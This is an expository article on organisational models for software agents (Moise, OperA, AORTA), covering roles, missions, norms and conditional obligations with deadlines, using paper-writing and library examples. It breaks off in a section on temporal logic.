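# Roles, Objectives and Conditional Obligations in Organisations of Software Agents

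## Autonomous agents, organisations and norms

In a multi-agent system, several programs, called agents, share an environment and each choose their own actions. When different people write the agents, no one can inspect or correct all of them, so the system's designers need another way to get them to work together usefully. One approach, copied from human organisations, is to describe a set of roles, the objectives of each role and the duties of whoever holds it, and then let the agents fill the roles. Designers write these descriptions in a language called an organisational model. Moise and OperA are two well-known organisational models, and AORTA is a framework that enables agents to reason about such descriptions. Agents can still disobey, so much of the theory concerns what counts as meeting or violating a duty, how software can keep track of this, and what should happen to an agent that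 fails.

### Cognitive agents

The models were developed around cognitive agents, programs that choose their actions from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Most cognitive agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan's 2020 survey, *BDI Agent Architectures*, traces this model to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who in 1987 described practical reasoning as weighing conflicting considerations. In the survey's account, an agent first decides which state of affairs to bring about and then how, usually by adopting a ready-made plan.

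Mental terms have technical meanings when used for software agents. Beliefs are stored data about the environment, other agents and the agent itself, and they can be wrong. Goals are usually states to reach or maintain. Plans are recipes that the programmer usually supplies in advance. An intention is a course of action the agent has committed to, and in practice it is often a stack of partly completed plans. *Agent programming in the cognitive era* (Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues, 2020) divides a plan into a head and a body. The head contains a trigger, which is the kind of event the plan responds to, and a context condition, which must hold for the plan to be usable. The body lists actions, tests and sub-goals.

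Consider an agent that sells second-hand books. It believes that it has an atlas in stock and that an online auction is open. It has a plan whose trigger is a new goal to sell a book and whose context condition is that an auction is open. The body of the plan is to obtain a bank account in the auction's country, list the book, and dispatch it when the money arrives. The agent then runs a cycle, over and over:

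1. **Sense.** Messages and sensor readings update the beliefs and goals. A message from the owner adds the goal of selling the atlas.
2. **Plan.** The interpreter, the program that runs the cycle, collects the plans whose trigger matches the new goal, keeps those whose context condition is true according to the agent's beliefs, and selects one. That plan becomes an intention.
3. **Act.** The interpreter executes a step of the intention. Here the step is a sub-goal, the bank account, so the next cycle looks for a plan to achieve it and puts that plan on top of the stack.

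The agent executes only a step or so at a time, so it can react if the auction closes while it is still opening the account.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, used air traffic control to argue that a program needs beliefs, desires and intentions. It needs beliefs because no single reading shows the full state of the airspace, and desires because it has several objectives that may not all be achievable together. It needs intentions because a program that recalculates its best action after every change may spend its time calculating, while one that runs every plan to the end may persist with a plan that no longer makes sense. Storing the current choice as an intention lets the agent keep to it until something important changes. In OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, the agent that scheduled landings kept to a sequence until it believed that all the aircraft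 had landed or that the next one could no longer meet its assigned time, so a change in the wind did not by itself reopen the schedule. If such an agent takes on a duty from outside, it has to fit that duty in with its existing commitments.

### Open systems and the idea of an organisation

OASIS ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, all with the single purpose of landing aircraft safely and in a good order. By contrast, the bidders and the auctioneer that the bookseller deals with may come from unknown programmers and have purposes of their own. The auction is an open system, meaning that agents built by different people may enter and leave it.

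*Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies* (Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, 2006) identifies three features of such societies. The members' internal architectures are not public, the members need not share a notion of overall benefit, and nobody can predict their behaviour and interactions. An auction house that cannot look inside a bidder, for example, cannot check beforehand that the bidder will pay. Even if it could, a bidder that works correctly might have good reason not to pay, since its owner's interests differ from the seller's. Agents that are both competent and well-meaning can still interact in ways that no one foresaw. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt therefore expect some agents to fail to follow the rules and others to choose not to.

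Auctions are the usual example, but the same conditions hold across the Web. In *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022) imagine a vaccination programme in which a patient registered with a clinic in one state wants to be vaccinated in another. Agents may act for patients and medical staff, the eligibility rules change often, and no authority controls all the agents.

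Human institutions have long dealt with members whose minds nobody can inspect, partly by describing positions instead of people. *Programming Organization-Aware Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Hindriks and Jonker, 2009) explains organisational models by comparing them to a disaster plan, which sets out what police officers and firefighters should do without saying who they will be. *A Framework for Normative MultiAgent Organisations* (Boissier and Hübner, 2009) gives the example of a rule that any agent adopting the role "student" in the group "laboratory" must write a thesis. The rule names no particular agent, so it stays in force when the students change. The designer can also revise it without changing any agent's code.

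The drawback of this separation is that a specification only describes the organisation. Jensen, Dignum and Villadsen (2017) point out in *A Framework for Organization-Aware Agents* that it provides structure but no control over the agents, and no way of ensuring that they do what their roles require. The specification can also differ from what actually happens. Boissier and Hübner distinguish the specification from the organisation as it runs, with agents joining, leaving and adopting roles, and distinguish both from each agent's own picture of the organisation. Those pictures may be out of date or inconsistent with one another, which will matter when agents have to work out for themselves who is obliged to do what.

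### Obligation, permission and prohibition

A norm is a rule about what agents in a role ought to do (an obligation), may do (a permission) or must not do (a prohibition). Deontic logic, the logic of such notions, writes Oφ for "it ought to be the case that φ". In its standard form, a state φ is forbidden when O¬φ holds and permitted when O¬φ does not hold. In the auction, a winning bidder is obliged to pay, bidders are forbidden to bid out of turn, and a bidder who has paid is permitted to leave.

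Oφ can be true while φ is false, which is why obligation has a separate notation. Artikis and his co-authors treat an open system as a normative system, in which what is the case may differ from what ought to be the case. In an ordinary program, any departure from the specification is a bug. With norms, the designer can describe a departure, attach consequences to it, and keep the system running.

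Permission is different from ability and power. Anyone at a meeting is able to bang the table with a mallet, but only the chair has the power to close the meeting by doing so, because under the institution's rules the chair's bang counts as closing it. The chair can have this power without having permission to use it. For example, the rules might forbid the chair to close the meeting while an item is still under discussion. Banging the mallet then would still close the meeting, but it would also break a rule.

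Approaches also differ in what norms govern. Boissier and Hübner allow norms about either actions or goals. Jensen and colleagues attach obligations only to states. For example, a borrower is obliged to ensure that the library has its book back, whether by carrying it there or by sending a friend. This suits an open system, since the designer may not know what actions a new agent can perform. Obligations in Moise and AORTA also have a condition and a deadline.

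### Regimentation and regulation

Given a norm, the designer still has to decide what to do about agents that might break it. Jensen and colleagues illustrate the options with a conference management system. The programme chair can have the system refuse any paper that arrives after the submission deadline. This is regimentation, which makes a forbidden act impossible. The chair can also let authors submit papers that ignore the formatting instructions and then sanction those papers. This is regulation, which leaves the act possible and responds to violations, usually with a sanction, a consequence that an agent incurs for its conduct. (Many authors write "enforcement" for regulation.)

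Artikis and his co-authors credit the term "regimentation" to Jones and Sergot (1993) and describe two ways to do it. Auction software can block the transmission of a forbidden bid, or it can define valid bids so that the forbidden one has no effect. In both cases the mechanism must be outside the agents, because it has to work on agents of any design. Boissier and Hübner place it in the shared software through which agents take part in the organisation. If a group may have only one leader, a second agent's request to adopt that role fails.

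In return, the designer gets a strong guarantee that no late paper enters the conference, whoever wrote the agent that tried to submit it. Regulation offers a much weaker guarantee. The chair may be able to guarantee a sanction for every badly formatted paper, but, as Jensen and colleagues stress, nobody can guarantee that the sanction will fix the problem or change what the author does.

Artikis and his co-authors argue that designers usually have very limited opportunities to regiment behaviour effectively. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that a hard constraint may be impossible to build, and that it allows no exceptions even where they are justified, as when a driver exceeds the speed limit in an emergency. Jensen and colleagues also expect a system that filters every interaction to run less efficiently. In the conference example, the software can refuse a late paper, but it cannot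 produce a review that a referee has failed to write. Regimentation works well for prohibitions but much less well for obligations to do something, at least where the platform cannot control the agent's internal workings. Since organisations exist largely to get things done, this seems to me the main reason regimentation is not enough on its own.

Since organisations exist largely to get things done, this is probably the main reason why regimentation cannot carry the whole load.

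Regulating agents requires some way to notice violations. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) observes that programmers have to build monitoring into agents that watch one another, whereas a central monitor has difficulty when there are many agents. Boissier and Hübner think software can detect an unmet norm automatically, but deciding whether it amounts to a violation, and whether it deserves a sanction, takes deliberation. A sanction may also need a further sanction to enforce it. For example, a passenger without a ticket gets a fine, and one who refuses to pay the fine has to leave the train.

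According to *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018), researchers broadly agree that agents in open systems could also break a norm deliberately when they judge that they would be better off despite the sanction. How much this matters depends on the norm. An author who accepts a small penalty to save a day of reformatting does little harm, but a buyer who disappears because that is cheaper than paying defeats the purpose of the auction. Real systems tend to mix the two approaches, as the conference does.

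### Organisation-aware agents

A sanction can deter only an agent that connects it with the rule it broke. Jensen and colleagues warn that an agent that does not understand the organisational model will not know what its role requires and may not understand the sanction either, in which case the sanction may have no effect. This problem has led to interest in organisation-aware agents, which can read an organisational specification and reason about whether and how to act on it.

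The bookseller begins this reasoning before it joins. It has to recognise that the role of seller would serve its goal, that the role requires a local bank account, and that it has a plan for opening one. The role may not fit the agent's preferences exactly. In an example from van Riemsdijk and her co-authors, the agent would prefer to sell a series of books to a single buyer, but the auction offers no way to specify this. The agent must then decide whether selling the books matters more than keeping them together. It must also reason about leaving, since the rules may forbid an agent to leave before it has paid what it owes.

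An agent has to turn a general role description into particular actions. The role of police officer may only require its holder to keep people away from hazards, so the agent must work out that a chemical leak calls for road blocks. Van Riemsdijk and her co-authors add the complication that firefighters reach the leak before the police do, but the rules reserve the role of police officer for holders of a police diploma. An agent that can only follow its specification cannot consider whether the firefighters should set up the road blocks anyway. A more capable agent can weigh the benefit of breaking the rule against the likely sanction, and a still more capable one can consider whether the organisation should change the rule.

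Awareness therefore differs from obedience. A programmer can build an agent to fit one role exactly, and it will comply without understanding the rules, but only until they change or it moves to another organisation. An organisation-aware agent can cope with both changes, and it can also understand an obligation and decide to violate it. It also needs a shared vocabulary. Jensen and colleagues assume that the agent and the specification use terms such as "paid" or "returned" in the same sense, which is a substantial assumption when strangers wrote the two.

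### The main models

The original model, *MOISE*, dates from 2000 and describes an organisation through roles, the links that regulate exchanges between agents, and groups of agents that interact closely. In *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002) noted that existing models usually covered either the structure of an organisation or its functioning. Their extension, Moise+, covers both and connects them through norms. Virginia Dignum's Utrecht doctoral thesis, *A Model for Organizational Interaction* (2004), presented OperA, which, like Moise+, specifies norms independently of the agents. AORTA, introduced in 2014, takes an existing organisation as given and adds a component that lets a cognitive agent reason about it. Jensen and colleagues added conditional obligations with deadlines in an article that appeared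 online in January 2016, and also showed how to translate OperA models into AORTA's terms. Moise is now part of JaCaMo, a platform for programming BDI agents together with their environment and their organisation. Kampik and colleagues reported in 2022 that this kind of agent programming was thriving in universities but that industry had barely begun to adopt it.

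## Roles and objectives

A role is a named position in an organisation that carries expectations for whichever agent takes it up. Jensen (2015), in *Model Checking AORTA*, describes it as a kind of exchange in which the holder becomes responsible for certain objectives and gets access to shared objects or to groups of other agents. An objective is a state of affairs that the organisation wants someone to bring about, such as a paper having an abstract.

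The standard example in the Moise literature is an organisation for writing a scientific paper, with one editor and one to five writers. In *Moise tutorial*, Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2010) assign these roles to three agents named after themselves. Jaime is the editor, and Jomi and Olivier are the writers.

Jaime is a program and "editor" is an entry in a specification, so each can exist without the other. One role can have several holders, and Kampik and colleagues note that one agent can hold several roles at once, even in different organisations. Moise records each assignment of a role to an agent as a fact, play(a, ρ, g), which means that agent a plays role ρ in group g.

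An agent has its capabilities before it joins any organisation. Jensen and colleagues define a capability as a state that the agent can achieve. For a BDI agent, this means having at least one plan triggered by the goal of reaching that state. The test is weak, since an agent with a plan for compiling references counts as capable of compiling them even if the plan usually fails.

A role also differs from a task, which ends when someone finishes it. Writing the abstract is a task, but Jaime is still the editor after the paper is complete and Jaime's program starts another.

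### Moise's structural specification

A Moise specification has three parts. The structural part describes roles and groups, the functional part describes goals, and the normative part states which roles may or must take on which goals. *Moise specifications* (Hübner, 2013) formally defines all three. There, a role is only an identifier, to which the specification attaches everything else about the role.

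Roles can inherit from other roles. In the paper-writing organisation, editor and writer are sub-roles of a general role, author, so any links or compatibilities the designer states for authors also apply to editors and writers. The relation is transitive, and two different roles cannot each be a sub-role of the other. Every hierarchy has a built-in role called soc at the top. Agents can play a defined role only if a group lists it. The paper-writing group lists editor and writer but not author, so no agent can be just an author.

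Links connect roles to one another. Formally a link is a tuple ⟨s, t, k, p⟩: a source role s, a target role t, a kind k and a scope p. The scope says whether the link holds inside one group or between groups. There are three kinds:

- **Acquaintance** allows the holder of the source role to know about the holders of the target role.
- **Communication** allows it to send them messages.
- **Authority** gives it authority over them.

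Authority implies communication, and communication implies acquaintance. In the example, the editor has authority over writers, authors may communicate with authors, and writers have an acquaintance link to the editor. The acquaintance link is redundant because editors and writers both inherit the communication link from author, so every writer can already communicate with the editor and must therefore be acquainted with it.

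The links also differ in how strongly they are enforced. In *S-Moise+*, Hübner, Sichman and Boissier describe an early organisation platform, meaning shared software that stores the state of an organisation and applies its rules. An agent that asked the platform for the organisation's state received information only about the agents that its acquaintance links entitled it to know about. The platform ensured every element of the model except authority. Its developers thought that ensuring authority would probably require changes to the agents' own reasoning, which an open system cannot count on. An editor's authority over a writer therefore specifies how the writer ought to treat the editor's requests, but the writer's programmer may have ignored it.

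A group specification sets the minimum and maximum number of agents for each role, such as exactly one editor and one to five writers. The platform enforces the maximum when an agent tries to adopt a role, so a second agent trying to become editor gets an error. It cannot enforce the minimum this way because every group starts out empty. A group below its minimum can exist, but it is not "well formed", and under Hübner's 2013 rules it cannot take responsibility for a piece of work.

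Groups can contain subgroups, though the paper-writing example does not need them. The tutorial's other example is a football team with two subgroups, a defence and an attack. Each subgroup may have a leader, but the whole team must have exactly one. If the team's leader is in the attack and steps down, both subgroups remain well formed, but the team does not because it no longer has a leader.

By default, an agent that already plays a role in a group may adopt only roles that the designer has declared compatible with that role. In the paper-writing organisation, editor and writer are compatible in both directions, so Jaime may write sections as well as edit.

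The limits apply to the number of agents in each role, and nothing requires the editor and the writer to be different agents. If Jaime adopted both roles, the group would have its one editor and one writer, so it would count as well formed with a single member. A designer who wants two agents to work on the paper has to leave out the compatibility between the roles.

### Goals, plans and missions

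Moise calls an objective a goal. The functional specification arranges goals in a tree, called a scheme, with the organisation's overall goal at the root and goals that individual agents can achieve at the leaves. A plan splits a goal into sub-goals with one of three operators:

- **Sequence.** All the sub-goals have to be achieved, in the given order.
- **Choice.** One, and only one, of the sub-goals has to be achieved.
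- **Parallel.** All the sub-goals have to be achieved, in any order or at the same time.

A plan can use only one operator, so to express "first g1, then either g2 or g3", the designer must add an auxiliary goal that stands for the choice and put it second in the sequence.

The root goal of the example is the finished paper, which has two subgoals, a first draft version followed by a submission version. The first draft requires a title, an abstract and section titles, in that order. The submission version requires writing the sections and then finishing off, which consists of the conclusion and the references and can be done in parallel. The only choice is in a small side scheme for supervising the work, where the editor can either sanction or reward an agent.

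The tree does not say who does what. That is the job of missions. A mission is a bundle of goals that an agent commits to as a whole, and it has its own minimum and maximum number of agents. The example has three:

- **mMan**, for exactly one agent, covers the title, abstract, section titles and conclusion, and also the root goal.
- **mCol**, for one to five agents, covers writing the sections.
- **mBib**, for exactly one agent, covers the references.

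The editor may take mMan, while writers must take mCol and mBib. The normative part sets the limits and deadlines. In the tutorial, Jaime commits to mMan, Jomi to mCol, and Olivier to both mCol and mBib.

Putting missions between roles and goals, instead of listing the goals under each role, lets the designer specify that only one agent should compile the references but that any writer can do it. This avoids inventing a separate role of bibliographer. Hübner and colleagues, in presenting S-Moise+, stress another advantage, which is that the structure and functioning of the organisation are nearly independent. The designer can therefore change one without rewriting the other and then adjust only the norms that connect them.

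Some goals belong to no mission. For example, no agent commits to "first draft version" itself, which counts as achieved when its sub-goals are. For goals that do belong to a mission, the designer can state how many agents must achieve them. The default is all the agents committed to the goal, so if Jomi and Olivier have both committed to writing sections, the conclusion has to wait until both report that they are done.

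### When a goal is enabled

An agent with several goals needs to know which of them it can pursue now. Moise calls such a goal enabled. Every goal starts in a waiting state, becomes enabled when its preconditions are met, and ends up either satisfied or impossible. Hübner's 2013 version translates the goal tree into an explicit list of preconditions:

| Goal | Meaning | Goals that must come first | Mission |
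|---|---|---|---|
| wtitle | Title | none | mMan |
| wabs | Abstract | wtitle | mMan |
| wsectitles | Section titles | wabs | mMan |
| fdv | First draft version | wsectitles | none |
| wsecs | Sections | fdv | mCol |
| wconc | Conclusion | wsecs | mMan |
| wrefs | References | wsecs | mBib |
| finish | Finishing off | wconc, wrefs | none |
| sv | Submission version | finish | none |
| wp | Whole paper | sv | mMan |

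The software never marks fdv, finish or sv as enabled, because no agent is supposed to pursue them directly. The sample run in the tutorial follows the table. Jaime writes the title, the abstract and the section titles. Jomi and Olivier write sections, Jaime adds the conclusion, Olivier compiles the references, and Jaime declares the paper finished. The platform tells each agent when one of its goals becomes enabled, so the agents' programmers wrote no messages to synchronise these steps.

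The 2010 tutorial uses a different procedure, which works down from the root. A goal is enabled only if the scheme is well formed, meaning that every mission has enough agents, and some agent has committed to the goal. If another goal comes immediately before it in a sequence, that goal must be satisfied. Otherwise, the parent goal must be enabled. Taken literally, this procedure would never enable the title goal in the tutorial's own example. The title comes first in its sequence, so its parent, "first draft version", must be enabled, but no agent has committed to that parent goal. The sample runs show that the software did not behave this way, and the explicit lists of 2013 avoid the problem.

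The versions also differ on whether Jaime should start before anyone else has signed up. Under the 2010 procedure, he has to wait until agents have taken all three missions. Under the 2013 rules, the title is enabled from the start, but Jaime has no duty to write it until the scheme is well formed. In a log from the older S-Moise+ software, he finishes the whole first draft before Jomi's program has started. Waiting protects an agent from working on a paper that nobody will complete, but leaves it idle for a while. The 2013 rules seem the most sensible of the three, since they let the agent whose work might be wasted decide whether to start early.

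All of this depends on what agents report. The demonstration agents in the tutorial print a line such as "Writing abstract!" and then set the goal to satisfied. The platform checks that the goal was enabled and that the agent had committed to it, but not that an abstract exists.

### AORTA's smaller vocabulary

AORTA describes roles and objectives with just four predicates:

- role(Role, Objs) gives a role's name and its set of main objectives.
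- obj(Obj, SubObjs) gives an objective and its set of sub-objectives.
- dep(Role1, Role2, Obj) states that Role1 depends on Role2 for an objective.
- rea(Ag, Role) states that agent Ag enacts the role.

Jensen recasts the paper-writing organisation in these terms, with Alice as editor and Bob as writer. Written out, it looks roughly like this:

```
role(editor, {fdv, sv})
role(writer, {wsec, wref})
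obj(fdv, {wtitle, wabs, wsectitle})
obj(sv, {wsec, wref, wcon})
dep(writer, editor, fdv)
dep(editor, writer, wsec)
dep(editor, writer, wref)
rea(alice, editor)
rea(bob, writer)
```

Agents coordinate largely through the dep predicate, which records that one role depends on another for an objective. If Alice is considering an objective for which her role depends on writers, such as writing the sections, her AORTA component generates an option to ask a writer to achieve it. Once Alice believes that the first draft is done, the component generates an option to tell the writers, because their role depends on hers for that draft. Rules written by Alice's programmer determine whether she acts on these options.

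Jensen, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Dimensions of Organizational Coordination*, add that agents with the same objective should also tell each other when someone has achieved it, as should agents taking part in the same stage of the work. The dependencies above do not cover two writers who are both working on the sections, so a designer would have to add that writers depend on writers. The paper also notes that dividing objectives finely makes agents more likely to do things in the intended way, but leaves them less room to adapt. Surgery, for example, needs strict guidelines, but a surgeon must still be able to respond when something unexpected happens.

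In AORTA, each agent stores these predicates in its own beliefs, and there is no central record of the organisation. Bob may not know that Alice has become the editor, or may wrongly think that she has resigned. In Moise, by contrast, the platform records which agent plays which role.

### Translating Moise and OperA models into AORTA

AORTA's vocabulary is small because its designers wanted agents to be able to use specifications written in other models. In *The AORTA Architecture*, Jensen, Dignum and Villadsen briefly indicate how Moise would map onto this vocabulary. A goal in a mission becomes an objective, and a role becomes responsible for the missions it may or must pursue.

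In the paper-writing organisation, this gives the editor all the goals of mMan, and gives writers the sections and the references. Some information is lost. The editor was free to decline mMan, but the predicates do not distinguish "may" from "must". Exactly one writer was responsible for the references, but now every writer has them as an objective. The predicates also cannot represent groups, links, compatibility or the limits on numbers. They do not distinguish sequence, choice and parallel either, since obj holds only an unordered set. The version of AORTA in *The AORTA Architecture* had an extra predicate for the order of objectives, but the later version expresses order through conditional obligations.

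Jensen and colleagues give a much fuller translation for OperA. An OperA role has six parts: a name, objectives, sub-objectives, rights, norms and a type, which is either external or institutional. The name and objectives go into `role`, and the sub-objectives go into `obj`. The norms become obligations, as do the ordered milestones that OperA uses to describe the stages of the work. The translation drops the rights and the type. It also drops groups, which AORTA cannot express.

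OperA distinguishes three kinds of dependency between roles. In a hierarchy one agent can delegate to another, in a market agents bid for work, and in a network they make requests. The translation represents all three as dep, which does not involve authority. Even if the editor's relation to writers were hierarchical, a request from Alice to Bob would carry no more weight in the translated model than one from Bob to Alice.

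The loss of rights matters when an agent is choosing a role. Jensen describes roles as carrying rights as well as demands, but the role predicate lists only the demands. An agent that reads the translated model can see that an editor must produce a draft, but not that an editor might get access to the journal's submission system, which may be the agent's only reason for wanting the role.

Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that OperA is the richer model, and they present the translation as a starting point for a designer to correct by hand. Most of what the translation keeps is what a single agent needs in order to know what to do and whom to ask. Much of what it drops, such as limits on numbers and compatibility, concerns the membership as a whole. Applying these limits requires information about all the members, which AORTA lacks because it works inside one agent. *An Organizationally-Oriented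 Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar reduction when it connects Moise+ to agents that learn by trial and error. It keeps roles, missions, permissions and obligations, and leaves out links and compatibilities on the ground that they are inherent to roles.

### Entering a role

Moise does not cover an agent's reasons for adopting a role, as Hübner et al. state in their account of S-Moise+, so the programmer supplies them. Jaime's program, for example, contains the belief that he wants to be an editor in paper-writing groups and a plan to adopt any role he wants whenever a suitable group appears. Another agent in the tutorial joins a group only if a friend created it.

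AORTA makes some of this reasoning explicit. Let cap(α) be the set of states that agent α can achieve, and let Os be the main objectives of a role. If α does not already hold the role, it becomes an option for α when

cap(α) ∩ Os ≠ ∅,

that is, when the agent can achieve at least one of the role's main objectives. An agent that can write sections but has no idea how to compile references therefore gets the option of becoming a writer. An agent that can only think up titles does not get the option of becoming an editor, because in the version above the title is a sub-objective and does not count.

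Passing this test only puts the role on the agent's list. The agent's own goals then come in through rules of the form "option : context → action". In an example from Jensen and colleagues, an agent called Eve is capable of acting both as a bidder for a building contract and as an evaluator of bids, so both roles become options. One of her rules lets her become a bidder if she has the goal of submitting a bid, and another lets her become an evaluator if she has the goal of evaluating bids. She has the second goal, so she enacts the evaluator role. (Jensen's slightly earlier version worked from goals alone. Alice became the editor because her programmer had given her an artificial goal named "editor".)

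Jensen and colleagues also describe earlier research with stricter standards. There, a role is compatible with an agent if the role's objectives are a subset of the agent's goals and the agent's plans can achieve them. This compatibility is between an agent and a role, whereas Moise's is between two roles. A role is consistent with an agent if the role's objectives do not conflict with the agent's goals.

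Very few agents would be compatible with the editor role in this sense, since they would have to want an abstract, section titles and a conclusion before anyone asked for them. Consistency is a more realistic minimum, which an agent would fail to meet if it wanted to keep the paper's results secret. An agent would ordinarily fall between the two, with no prior interest in most of the role's objectives but accepting them for the sake of something else. It must still decide which objectives come first when time is short. The same research calls enactment social if the agent gives priority to the role's objectives, and selfish if it gives priority to its own.

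The models also differ in what happens when the agent acts on its decision. On the S-Moise+ platform, an agent's request to adopt a role has to meet four conditions:

1. The group must include the role.
2. The group must have room for another player of it.
3. The role must be compatible with the agent's other roles in the same group.
4. The role must be compatible with its roles in other groups.

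In AORTA, an agent takes on a role by adding rea(α, ρ) to its own beliefs, and it gains an option to tell the others. The only conditions are that the role exists and that the agent does not already hold it. Two agents could therefore both become the editor, each unaware of the other until a message arrived. Jensen and colleagues accept such inconsistencies as realistic. They also see an advantage in having no central authority, since the same framework can then serve organisations with different entry rules.

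### Leaving a role

Giving up a role, or deactment, is harder than taking one up because other agents may be relying on the holder. In S-Moise+, an agent can give up a role only after finishing the missions that go with it, and it finishes a mission when every goal in it is either satisfied or declared impossible. To leave the organisation, it must have no roles or missions left. Olivier therefore cannot abandon the references halfway through, though he can declare them impossible and then leave. The tutorial lists settings that turn these checks off, and a designer who uses them must decide what happens to the duties of an agent that leaves early.

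In AORTA, leaving a role becomes an option when the agent believes that all the role's main objectives have been achieved. Jensen and colleagues say in their general description that an agent should also consider leaving a role that is no longer useful to it, but their formal rule omits this case. An agent that has lost interest in a role, or has found that it cannot perform it, therefore cannot leave unless the programmer attaches the action of leaving to some other option.

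### An agent with conflicting roles

Suppose that the paper-writing organisation adds a reviewer, who decides whether the paper is good enough, and that Jomi is a writer who would also like to review. In Moise the designer has to do nothing to prevent this. Writer and reviewer are incompatible unless the specification says otherwise, so the platform refuses Jomi's request. (A designer can instead allow the combination to occur and have someone respond to it.)

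If the reviewers form a separate group, this protection requires the platform to compare roles across groups as well, which S-Moise+ does under the fourth condition above. In the tutorial's football team, the designer declared midfielder and leader compatible only within one group. A midfielder in the attack could therefore lead the attack, but he gets an error when he asks to lead the defence. Hübner's 2013 rules check for incompatible roles only within a single group, and he notes that the check across groups is still to be added. Under those rules, Jomi could review his own paper by joining the reviewers' group.

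AORTA has no compatibility predicate, so a conflict between roles has to be expressed as an obligation. AORTA's obligations require an agent to achieve a state at some point, whereas a ban on combining roles requires it to maintain one. The obvious translation of an OperA conflict therefore fails. It obliges a writer to achieve the state of not being a reviewer before the review ends. As Jensen and colleagues point out, Jomi is not a reviewer when this obligation arises, so he has already fulfilled it and it disappears. He can then become a reviewer without violating anything.

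Their remedy is an obligation to give up one role, which arises only when the agent holds both. This works, but it is weaker than refusing the second role, because the agent may hold both until the deadline, and by then Jomi may have read the other reviewers' comments. When the conflict is supposed to hold at all times, the translated obligation has no deadline, so it can never be violated and Jomi could keep both roles indefinitely. For a serious conflict of interest, a designer would do better with a platform that refuses the second role.

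Neither approach detects conflicts that arise from the agent's circumstances. The editor and writer roles are compatible in the example, but if Jaime holds both and his plans for them need the same afternoon, nothing in the specification resolves the conflict, and he has to settle it among his own intentions.

### An objective that nobody can achieve

Suppose that none of the agents knows how to compile references. Moise's conditions for adopting a role cover the group, the number of agents in the role and the agent's other roles, but not the agent's abilities. Olivier can therefore become a writer and commit to mBib, and with every mission filled, the scheme counts as well formed. The agents write the title, abstract, section titles and sections before the references are enabled, and Olivier then finds that he has no plan for them.

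He can declare the goal impossible, as a sample plan in the tutorial does for the sections. But "finishing off" requires both the references and the conclusion, so it becomes impossible too, and the failure spreads up the goal tree to the paper itself. The agents discover the gap after doing nearly all the work. If the designer had allowed two alternative methods for the references, the agents might still have finished the paper by using the other one.

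Under AORTA's entry rule, a role stays empty if no agent can achieve any of its main objectives. However, an agent that can write sections but not references can still take a writer role that covers both. The result is then the same as in Moise, unless a dependency lets the writer delegate the references to another agent.

The holder of a role need not be able to achieve every objective in it, as long as each objective can reach someone who can. *The AORTA Architecture* includes an example in which medics and police officers respond to a fight between football fans. One of the medics' objectives is to remove people who block their way, which they may not be able to do themselves. In the specification, medics depend on officers for this, so a medic who is stuck asks an officer.

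Jensen quotes a definition along these lines from earlier work on the logic of organisations. In a good organisation, whenever the organisation can achieve something and some of its roles are responsible for it, a chain of delegation leads from those roles to agents that can do it. This condition would expose a missing dependency between medics and officers, but not the missing bibliographer, because it applies only to what the organisation can already achieve. An organisation in which nobody can compile references therefore meets the condition trivially. A designer also needs to check that the members between them can achieve every objective the work requires.

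That check needs information about the agents. *Active Exploitation of Redundancies in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Systems* (2021) contrasts Moise+, which only states whether an agent is suitable for a role, with OMACS, another organisational model, which analyses what agents are capable of. Robots with one owner can supply this information reliably, but in an open system it has to come from the agents themselves. Jensen and colleagues describe an extension of OperA in which a gatekeeper admits agents to a role based on what they say they can do. The gatekeeper would admit an agent that overstates its abilities, as well as one that mistakenly believes its plan will work.

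## Conditional obligations with deadlines

A role's objectives describe what its holder should bring about, but not when the duty begins or how long the holder has to meet it. AORTA adds both with conditional obligations, which Jensen and colleagues explain through the example of a borrowed book. Suppose a library has agents called readers. A rule that readers ought to return books makes no sense for a reader who has not borrowed one, so the obligation needs a condition. It also needs a deadline to set how long the reader has to return the book.

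It is easy to tell when someone violates a prohibition. A reader breaks a rule against writing in the books by writing in one. Jensen and colleagues consider two ways to define a similar point of violation for the obligation to return a book. The first counts readers as violators until they return the book, but then every borrower becomes a violator on leaving the building. The second counts them as violators only once they can no longer return it. This works if a reader burns the book, but not if a reader keeps it for thirty years, because they could still return it tomorrow.

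*Event Systems and Access Control* interprets an obligation without a deadline as a liveness property, a requirement that something happen eventually. No finite record can show that such a requirement has failed, because the event could still happen after the record ends. An organisation that penalises violations has to know when they occur, so its obligations need deadlines.

The resulting formula is O_r(p < δ | c), which means that once the condition c holds, an agent in role r ought to achieve p before the deadline δ. For the library, Jensen and colleagues write

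O_reader(returned(Book) < Deadline | borrowed(Book)).

Formally, the deadline δ describes a state, and an unfulfilled obligation becomes violated in the first state that fits the description. The description can refer to a date, as in "the due date has arrived", but it could also be "someone else has reserved the book".

### After activation

Once a reader has borrowed a book, only two facts matter, which give four combinations:

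| | Deadline not reached (¬δ) | Deadline reached (δ) |
|---|---|---|
| **Book not returned (¬p)** | The obligation is still active | The obligation is violated |
| **Book returned (p)** | The obligation is fulfilled | The outcome depends on which came first |

In the last case, a reader who returned the book before the deadline has fulfilled the obligation, and one who returned it afterwards has violated it. Both outcomes are permanent, so a late return does not erase the violation. AORTA's rules for updating an agent's records must determine the outcome when the return and the deadline occur at the same time.

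Other systems sometimes treat lateness differently. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (Akaichi, Flouris et al., 2025) adds start times and deadlines to GUCON, a language for rules about the use of data. In the paper's hospital example, a doctor must sign a diagnostic report within 12 hours of the patient's discharge. Under the paper's formal definition, the obligation is violated if the deadline has passed and no signature is on record. A doctor who signs after 20 hours would therefore stop being in violation but would not have fulfilled the obligation. The paper's algorithm, however, classifies a late signature as a violation. The algorithm's rule seems better to me, since under the definition agents could erase a violation by acting late.

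### The definition in temporal logic

Temporal logic describes how facts change over time. *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (Dignum and Dignum, 2018) describes organisations using a version in which time is a branching tree of states. A path is one possible history, and rt(i) is the state at position i on the path rt. The operator G means "always from now on" and A means "on every path from here", so AG φ means that φ will hold forever, whatever happens.

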